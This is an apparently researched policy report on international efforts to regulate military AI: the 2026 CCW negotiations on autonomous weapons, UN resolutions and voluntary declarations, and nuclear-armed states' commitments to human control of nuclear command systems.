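
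The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Neither the US nor the Russian government answered its questions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a July draft, a draft of 3 September and the final report among the session's documents. Comparing them can show which words were removed, but the account of who removed them depends on the Post's sources.

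If the Harpy's signal-matching counts as AI, the verification rule would have stopped armies from using it as designed. The same applies to any other weapon that picks its own target out of reach of its crew. Governments that own such weapons had an obvious reason to want the rule removed. The requirements on predictability and reliability would have restricted them much less, since no commander wants an unreliable weapon, so it is less clear why these were removed too. One possible reason is that lawyers could later have used those words to argue that a particular weapon was illegal.

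According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told the committee preparing the review conference that the group had adopted the remaining text by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made, but still judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Türkiye's delegate, however, insisted that the references to human judgment and control set no new legal standard and that the group's work should not be the basis for a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript.

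### What governments want

The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions at the review conference, according to the legal news service Jurist. It accepts that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful, and in 2023 it joined several allies in proposing draft articles that listed prohibitions and precautions, all drawn from the existing law of war. But it resists new legal obligations that go beyond that law.

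Russia contends that the law of war already governs these weapons. It referred the conference to its 2024 working paper, where it argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and do so by consensus. Israel has taken a similar view of existing law and has argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. India has called a binding treaty premature and has worried about a widening technology gap between states, a greater concern for a country still building up its arms industry.

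In 2018 China announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover the Harpy or nearly anything else now in service. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once it had started and able to teach itself to exceed what its makers expected, and few commanders would want such a weapon. China later distinguished between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which resembles the two-tier approach, but it kept the demanding criteria for the unacceptable ones.

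The states that want a treaty argue that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led their campaign in 2026. The ICRC agrees that the law needs new rules. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called again for a binding instrument in August, alongside the UN (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

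The United States and Russia are right that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, and a treaty that merely repeated them would achieve little. But those rules do not specify how long before an attack a commander may make the necessary judgement, or how large an area that judgement may cover. The question of timing hardly comes up with an artillery shell, which lands a minute or so later, but when a drone searches for hours, the answer determines whether the attack is lawful. On this point the states that want new rules have the better argument, though the rolling text would have answered the question only vaguely.

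### The week in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' speaking rights rather than autonomous weapons. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia had refused to let two smaller CCW meetings adopt their agendas unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the observers' segment to stop if any state complained, which Ireland called "a prospective veto" on what observers could say. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions, so the two powers did not agree on everything. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

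Russia raised the dispute again on the Monday and, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), disrupted the opening of the review conference. When delegates got to autonomous weapons, they considered two timetables. The more popular proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. Bot Mutiny, again following the Guardian, attributes the one-year proposal to the seven leading states.

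At the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots published a new count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more carefully, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The figure also measures something different from August's count of 70 states, which had said they were ready to negotiate from one particular text. Even so, 98 states might well have been enough to settle the matter if the conference made decisions by vote.

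### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows a proposal through the successive drafts shown on screen in a closed meeting.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", undecided | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", undecided |
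| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

By Thursday evening, the drafts had also changed the main purpose of the new text, which was now to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". States had long argued over whether the law of war already suffices, and those who doubted the need for new rules were winning that argument before the last night began. The "framework protocol" of Friday afternoon puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework treaty.

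On Friday night the states that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions. They first accepted an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" instead of a protocol, then dropped the presumption. By 2:00 a.m. the draft no longer promised a treaty. Russia still refused it, and the conference adopted the weaker version shortly before 5:00 a.m.

Russia's demands about observers are on the public record because it made them in open session. Its general view that existing law is enough is also on the record. The objections on the last night are less certain. Løvold states as fact that Russia refused to accept "negotiate". He says it was only reported that Russia objected at 2:00 to that word and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

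The United States' role in the final hours is less clear. Løvold accuses both Russia and the United States of weakening the text during the week, but every objection he describes from the last night is Russian. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate. Under a consensus rule one objection is enough, so the United States may have had little need to speak once Russia was certain to object. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the United States would have blocked the treaty alone.

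### Half full or half empty

The experts now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a "glass half full or half empty". Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, saw "a significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach.

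The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, had asked for a finished treaty by 2026, but states have not agreed to begin negotiating one.

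The optimists' best evidence is the change in the mandate since 2023, when the parties asked only for "elements of an instrument". They have now asked for the instrument itself. The verb "elaborate" is also stronger than the night's bargaining made it seem. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in December 2024. Unlike the experts on autonomous weapons, however, that committee was told to write a convention and could vote if consensus failed.

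Dropping "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was therefore a bigger concession than dropping "negotiate". The new mandate requires a group of diplomats to keep drafting but imposes no duty on any army. The group could recommend a binding protocol in 2028, but Russia and the United States would have to consent to both the recommendation and the protocol's adoption.

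## What have UN resolutions and voluntary declarations on military AI achieved?

UN resolutions and voluntary declarations on military AI have led to reports, meetings and a shared vocabulary. They impose no legal duty on any army, and it is hard to find an army that clearly changed its practice because of them. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, a single government can block a decision, but the UN General Assembly decides by vote. It passed resolutions on these weapons by very large majorities in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and since 2024 it has also voted on other military uses of AI. Outside the UN, groups of governments have endorsed several voluntary texts. The United States backed most of the early UN and voluntary texts but has rejected the main ones since 2025.

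### The votes on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution twice. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually follows in December. All 193 member states belong to both bodies. Austria has been the lead sponsor of the resolutions on autonomous weapons.

Stop Killer Robots (2023) and the group's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported the first two committee results. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) covered the first plenary vote, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists both votes on the third resolution. The figures below are votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

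| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The committee approved a fourth resolution in autumn 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Small changes in these totals are weak evidence of a change in opinion, because many of them depend on which states were present. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, noted that five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, added their support in the full Assembly in 2024 after the committee stage. The 2023 plenary vote took place on 22 December, which may be why twelve fewer states voted yes than in committee.

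Russia and Belarus voted no in all three plenary votes. India voted no in 2023, but in 2025 it neither voted no nor abstained. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the next one, while Israel moved from abstaining to voting no. Bruun and colleagues attribute these shifts to the change of administration in Washington, rising geopolitical tension and objections to particular wording. China abstained in 2025.

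In the first resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report. Governments sent him 58 submissions, some of them joint, and the Red Cross and civil society groups sent another 33. In the second resolution, it ordered two days of consultations in New York, where states could raise subjects that the Geneva talks tend to leave aside because they focus on the law of war. Many states welcomed the chance to discuss police use of autonomous weapons and the danger of armed groups acquiring them.

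In its third resolution, the Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and called on the CCW's parties to finish the draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but it ordered no report or meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiating a treaty. Bruun and colleagues think governments were waiting to see what the Geneva experts would produce in 2026.

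Some states resisted even this mild request. In December 2025, the Assembly voted separately on several parts of the resolution. The paragraph encouraging further exchanges passed by 147 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. Support was weaker for the paragraph that mentioned future negotiations, a possible step towards a treaty. It passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions.

### How the United States went from sponsor to opponent

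In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, a phrase that covers intelligence, planning and targeting software as well as weapons. The Dutch government said in *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) that it wanted better global agreements on military AI and was worried about an arms race and about who would answer for a machine's mistakes. The United States was among the 22 states that put forward the draft, according to UN records. The Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239, which led to the Secretary-General's 2025 report on governments' views on military AI.

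A year later the same two countries proposed a follow-up, resolution 80/58, which mainly added a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

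Klare quotes American diplomats as saying that the resolution could lead to a regime designed to impose "centralized control over a critical technology". Nothing in the text would have imposed such control, and the Dutch delegate had told the committee that the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. The American worry about where the discussion might lead had some basis, since some governments at the meeting did go on to propose binding rules. But the United States had itself sponsored the resolution that began this discussion, so its change of position probably had more to do with the new administration's view of international regulation than with three days of talks.

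Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the military AI resolution but abstained the same day on the autonomous weapons resolution. Only the second mentioned negotiations, and both countries are building up their drone forces.

### Three days in Geneva

The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Resolution 80/58 opened it to every state, international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. The Netherlands and South Korea gave opening remarks, according to the office's *AIMD Informal Exchanges Agenda* (2026).

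Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes a meeting of UN members on military AI as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend, although one of the systems discussed was the American Maven Smart System, which US forces had used earlier that year to help identify targets in Iran. As a result, no US representative was there to explain how officers had checked what the software proposed.

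Many speakers raised the same worries about speed that governments had put in writing a year earlier. Proposals included a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. Klare described Russia's representative as "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure. The participants did not agree on what to do, though most thought more consultations would be useful.

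South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the next few months considering what the Assembly should do in the autumn. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour, according to the South Korean government's website (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

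The Assembly has moved from collecting written views to holding an informal meeting, and is now planning a dialogue with some structure. The planned dialogue is close to the dedicated process that Guterres recommended in 2025. But it does not have to end in an agreement, and the sponsors have been careful not to promise one.

### Declarations outside the UN

The sponsors of these resolutions, the Netherlands and South Korea, had already been working together on summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host, and Seoul hosted the second in September 2024. The third was due in September 2025 but took place in February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain. Each summit produced a voluntary text.

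The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit and published the final version that November.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, final text November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
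| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit | No | No |

The Hague text was the least demanding of the four, and the only one that both the United States and China endorsed. The organisers had not invited Russia. The governments that endorsed the text agreed that people should remain responsible for decisions made with AI, and invited one another to write national strategies and principles. They also welcomed the creation of an expert commission, which published its advice, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

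In Seoul, governments went into more detail, saying that armed forces should assess risks, keep appropriate human involvement in the use of force, and prevent AI from being used to help spread weapons of mass destruction. They also included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse the text.

At the A Coruña summit, governments were asked to accept about twenty principles, including clear chains of command, testing, training and, where national security allowed, sharing information about how they oversee the technology. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did so, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to hold themselves back while their adversaries carried on. Some governments endorse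 such texts weeks after a summit, so 35 may understate the final support. Still, a process meant to build a norm had lost a great deal of support in seventeen months, including that of the United States.

### Running the Political Declaration through the four tests

The American declaration is the best of these texts to examine closely because it is short and fairly specific. Its ten measures apply to all military AI, including the decision-support software that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out.

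It has no legal force. The State Department described it as a set of non-legally binding guidelines.

The measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, steps to reduce unintended bias, rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and a means of disengaging or switching off a system that does not behave as intended. These are sensible requirements, and several are specific enough for an engineer to apply. But many include the word "appropriate", which leaves each government to decide how much is enough.

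An army's software might propose a hundred targets a day to five analysts. Under the declaration, the army should train the analysts to understand what the software can and cannot do, and not to trust it out of habit. The declaration does not specify how long an analyst must spend on each target, or what share of proposals a team that reviews them properly would be expected to reject. The army could spend two minutes on each target and claim to comply. An outsider could show a clear failure to comply only in an extreme case, such as if nobody had tested the software at all.

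The endorsers include the United States, Britain, France and most of their allies, which together operate a large share of the world's military AI, but not China, Russia or India. A declaration with these endorsers is much better than one signed only by states without the technology, but it cannot settle anything between the main rivals.

The declaration fails the last test completely. Endorsing governments do not have to report on what they have done, and there are no inspectors. One measure says that a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods and data behind a system. This could help a conscientious ministry find its own mistakes, but it gives other states no way to learn about them.

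### The case that these texts matter

Supporters can reasonably answer that the four tests measure the wrong thing. A voluntary text may matter because it changes what officials treat as normal, and they may later write those norms into their own rules.

There is good evidence that ideas have spread between forums. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* (2024) traces the first UN resolution on military AI to the summits in The Hague and Seoul. The practice of considering a system over its whole life, from procurement to retirement, also spread from the summits to the UN. Governments also argue over wording, which suggests that they expect it to have consequences. Iran, for example, objected to the word "responsible", which implies that some military uses are acceptable.

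The resolutions have also made governments work out their positions. To answer a UN request, a foreign ministry must ask its defence ministry what AI the army uses and what rules apply. Few governments replied on military AI in 2025, but their replies gave the others a starting point. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised the REAIM commission, said the commission's report suggests many steps states can take nationally, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Responsible by Design*.

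There is much less evidence of changed practice. Japan may be the best example. It endorsed the American declaration in 2023, and in June 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials must sort projects by risk, and the riskier ones go through a legal and policy review, then a technical one. The first review covers, among other things, whether a human can stay involved. These procedures can stop a project, and they resemble the declaration's measures. But Japan also had domestic reasons to write the guidelines, including its long-standing position that it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. It might well have produced similar guidelines without the declaration.

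Legal reviews of new weapons would be a fairer test of voluntary texts. Few countries were known to carry out these reviews in 2019, and 58 governments have since endorsed a text that recommends them. The case for voluntary texts would be much stronger if a new count found twice as many countries doing reviews and most of the newcomers had endorsed the text. Secrecy need not prevent such a count, because an army can disclose that it has a review procedure without revealing the results.

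Supporters also point out that resolutions can contribute to customary law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can sometimes be evidence of what states regard as law, depending on their content and on how states voted. But it found that a long series of resolutions condemning nuclear weapons was not sufficient evidence, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained.

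The resolutions on autonomous weapons have far fewer opponents than the nuclear resolutions did, but their content is weaker. The nuclear resolutions declared that using the weapons would be illegal, whereas the Assembly has never said that about any autonomous weapon. It has mostly expressed concern and asked for further discussion. Courts also pay special attention to the practice of the states most affected by a proposed rule, and here those include the United States and Russia, which voted no.

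### The case that they take the place of law

Critics worry that voluntary texts let governments appear to be acting. A minister who has endorsed a declaration can tell parliament that the problem is being dealt with, and a government that opposes a treaty can offer the declaration as an alternative. The United States was resisting new treaty law in Geneva when it launched the Political Declaration. Bruun and colleagues note that the Secretary-General's 2025 report also recorded a concern that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive talks. There are many such initiatives, including the declaration on human control of AI weapons that France added in February 2025 and China's AI governance initiative.

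It is hard to show that the voluntary declarations prevented a treaty. Russia opposes binding rules with or without a voluntary text, and it has endorsed none of the four declarations. The United States has now turned away from both binding rules and voluntary declarations. If its officials had been using declarations to hold off a treaty, they would have had good reason to sign another in A Coruña, nine months before the review conference in Geneva.

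The criticism applies more strongly to the governments that want a treaty. They have had a majority in the UN General Assembly since 2023. The Assembly can open treaty negotiations itself, and it has adopted treaties that a consensus rule would have stopped. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later. China did not join until 2020, Russia has never signed, and the United States has signed but not ratified.

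On autonomous weapons, by contrast, the same majority used its 2025 resolution to ask the CCW to finish its work, even though Russia or the United States could block the result there. Many of these governments preferred the CCW because the major military powers belong to it. Human Rights Watch has long argued for the General Assembly instead because it is open to all countries. After November's conference, the drawbacks of relying on the CCW look greater.

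Taking the matter to the Assembly has a drawback too, because the states that have the weapons may not join the resulting treaty. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and it had a finished treaty seven months later. By October 2025 that treaty had 74 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons might attract more of the states that have them, since there are far more such states and some, including Germany and South Korea, have supported at least some of these texts. But even South Korea, which sponsors the military AI resolutions, has called binding rules premature. Governments that vote for a resolution may not have decided whether they would accept a treaty.

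## Have nuclear-armed states committed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons?

The United States, Britain, France and China, four of the nine nuclear-armed states, have promised to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises are political and not legally binding. The other five states have not made a comparable promise. None of the nine voted in favour when the UN General Assembly demanded human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025. A government could also technically keep its promise even if AI shaped most of what its leader saw before deciding.

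### Four places where an error can enter

AI could help with four steps of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): early warning, combining data from different sensors, advising leaders and sending orders. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows what could go wrong at each step, although the computers involved used nothing like modern AI.

Early warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. The Soviet satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising rocket would stand out against black space. On the night of the false alarm, the computer mistook glare from high clouds for one launch and then four more. An AI classifier might well have told the glare from a launch. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, lists fewer false alarms among the reasons states want AI in these systems. But nobody has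 recordings of a large nuclear attack to train a classifier on, so developers rely on missile tests and simulations. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warns that a system that does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations. Training data would lack events like an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

The next step is to combine the sensors' reports into one estimate, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose that an attack comes on one night in a million, and that a satellite detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. Over 100 million nights, the satellite would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1%. If a radar has the same error rates and its errors are independent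 of the satellite's, it will confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and only one of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors agree, the chance of a real attack is then about 99%. But if the same clouds trigger false alarms in both sensors, the second alarm adds no information and the chance is still about 1%. Software that wrongly treats the two sensors as independent would report 99%.

In 1983 all five launch warnings came from the same satellite system, so the later ones did not really confirm the first. Petrov, the duty officer, had no confirmation from ground radars either, though they could not have detected missiles for several more minutes. He also knew the satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.

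If Petrov had reported the attack as genuine, his superiors might have received his conclusion without his doubts. At this third step, a program that advises leaders could make matters worse by assuming the attack was real and comparing ways to retaliate. It might rank waiting for radar confirmation low, because the attack could destroy missiles still on the ground in the meantime. RSIS also notes that a model's recommendations can seem more objective than a colleague's, which makes them harder to question under pressure.

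AI could help with the last step by routing messages around damaged links and detecting forged orders, but it could also block genuine ones. If Soviet leaders had put their forces on alert and then cancelled the alert when their radars detected nothing, a filter for suspicious messages might have held back the cancellation because it contradicted everything sent in the previous ten minutes.

Governments keep secret how much they already use AI in their nuclear systems. ORF reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, which found American, Chinese and Russian interest in AI for early warning, command and targeting, but doesn't establish that any of them has deployed it. Some Russian sources also discussed using AI to plan retaliation. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the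 group's director, Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission. The commander was talking about analysing large streams of data, and his command has other work besides nuclear warning, so the remark doesn't show that AI has a part in launch decisions.

### What the four governments promised

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a paper on responsible practices for that year's review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The word "informing" extends it to the steps before the decision, including early warning. But each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

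When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such statement together with the United States. It is narrower than the 2022 wording and does not cover how the leader gets the information to decide. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI, which used the broader 2022 wording. China may have had other reasons for declining, but it evidently found the narrower promise easier to make.

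The United States also dropped the broader wording between the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, and the final version that November.

The Trump administration has repeated the 2022 promise. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on 31 October on behalf of all three governments, reaffirmed their "long-standing commitment" in nearly the same words as before. Three days later, the American delegate referred the committee to this joint statement as an account of US policy, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The statement did not mention the understanding between Biden and Xi, but a promise that covers all critical actions also covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. So as of autumn 2025 the administration stood by the substance of both pledges, even while rejecting most other international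 texts on military AI.

### A statement of policy in American law

In December 2024, the US Congress also used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 to declare it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act names three safeguards: how weapons function, the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

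Because this provision is part of a statute, only Congress can repeal it, which makes it harder to discard than a presidential statement. But it is a declaration of policy, which is a weak kind of law. It describes what "should not" happen, sets no penalty and gives nobody the right to sue. It also mainly covers how orders are carried out, so the Pentagon could let AI judge whether missiles were on their way and still argue that it had complied, provided that people launched the weapons.

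Congress had a stronger model in a bill that Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House introduced in April 2023. It would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. A spending ban prohibits something specific, and auditors can look for breaches. Even this bill did not cover the warning that precedes a launch.

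### The five that have promised less

Russia has accepted in general terms that people should control weapons that use AI, but it has not joined either nuclear pledge. Other governments have some reason to ask Russia for a pledge, because in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. People who worked on Perimeter have said that a small crew in a bunker kept the final decision.

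India told the UN in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in military uses of AI, but this general principle is not a pledge about nuclear weapons. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders keep tight control of the weapons and the country's military AI is at an early stage. Pakistan has criticised other countries' proposals on AI in nuclear command as incomplete but has not made a similar commitment itself.

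Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it would be difficult for it to announce who would control them. North Korea has come closest to contradicting the pledge. Under its 2022 law on nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not state that a machine would launch the missiles, and officers could carry out such a plan by hand. But the law is meant to persuade enemies that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation, and promising that a human will always decide would weaken that threat.

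### What the General Assembly demanded

In 2025, Mexico brought the question to the UN General Assembly, which addressed it in a dedicated resolution for the first time. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until they eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states that had not yet done so to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain, as far as security allowed, how they implement those policies. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

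"Demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only recommend. Mexico's delegate told the First Committee that the resolution created no new process or mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The request to publish policies would still have been useful, because outsiders can at least see whether a government has published one.

The committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) observed that some allies who rely on other countries' nuclear weapons for protection also opposed it or abstained. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China,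 India and Pakistan abstained. The broader resolution on military AI received far more support the same day.

### Why governments that promise human control voted no

The United States, Britain and France explained in a single sentence that they voted no because the text did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI. The criticism is fair, since the only benefits the preamble mentions are for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification, and it omits the possibility that AI could prevent a false alarm. Switzerland said the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Australia also wanted more balance, but both voted yes. Japan had a similar concern and only abstained. An unbalanced preamble seems a weak reason to vote against a demand for something the three governments say they already do.

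The scope of the demand probably mattered more. The three had promised human control of critical actions, which they defined themselves, while the Assembly asked for human control and oversight of entire NC3 systems. It also asked them to publish doctrines and explain how they apply them. RSIS thinks the nuclear-armed states were guarding against new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. The United States also objected on principle, having told the committee that it would reject any UN attempt to control AI.

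Russia's delegate said states had not agreed on what AI or human control means, so any commitment would be "speculative in nature" and open to different readings. He also thought the subject belonged in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among nuclear-armed states.

The lack of definitions is a problem because one government might say it has human control if an officer can cancel a launch, and another only if an officer has to start it. Switzerland voted in favour but also complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons. But an undefined term is a reason to hold talks about it, which the resolution proposed. Russia offered no timetable for the talks it preferred. The nuclear-armed states do know their own systems best, but other countries also have an interest because a war begun by mistake would affect them too.

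China abstained, but according to RSIS its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-armed states. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out the nuclear risks AI poses outside command systems and overlooked differences in how states manage and disclose theirs. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

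### The treaty meetings of 2026

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) seemed a better place to get a commitment from the major powers. Its 191 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and its review conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus. The first draft of a final document for the April and May 2026 conference referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, endorsed some version of the idea. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was removed.

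The conference failed on 22 May, when its president declined to put the last draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes this largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Even an agreed document would have been a political commitment, not an amendment to the treaty.

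Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for future negotiations. The evidence for this is thin, since InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. But the other nuclear-armed states did not treat that language as essential. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said his country had been prepared to accept the last draft, which left out a principle the United States had reaffirmed seven months earlier.

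At the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, held in New York, the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states on 4 December 2026 to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The treaty legally binds its parties never to have nuclear weapons, but they can only appeal to the states that do. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reported that speakers at a forum held around the conference warned that AI could leave leaders less time to weigh their options in a crisis.

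### When AI shapes what the leader sees

The texts differ in how many of the four steps they cover.

| Text | What humans must control | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Actions critical to informing or executing a decision | All four, where the government considers them critical |
| US–China affirmation, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None directly |
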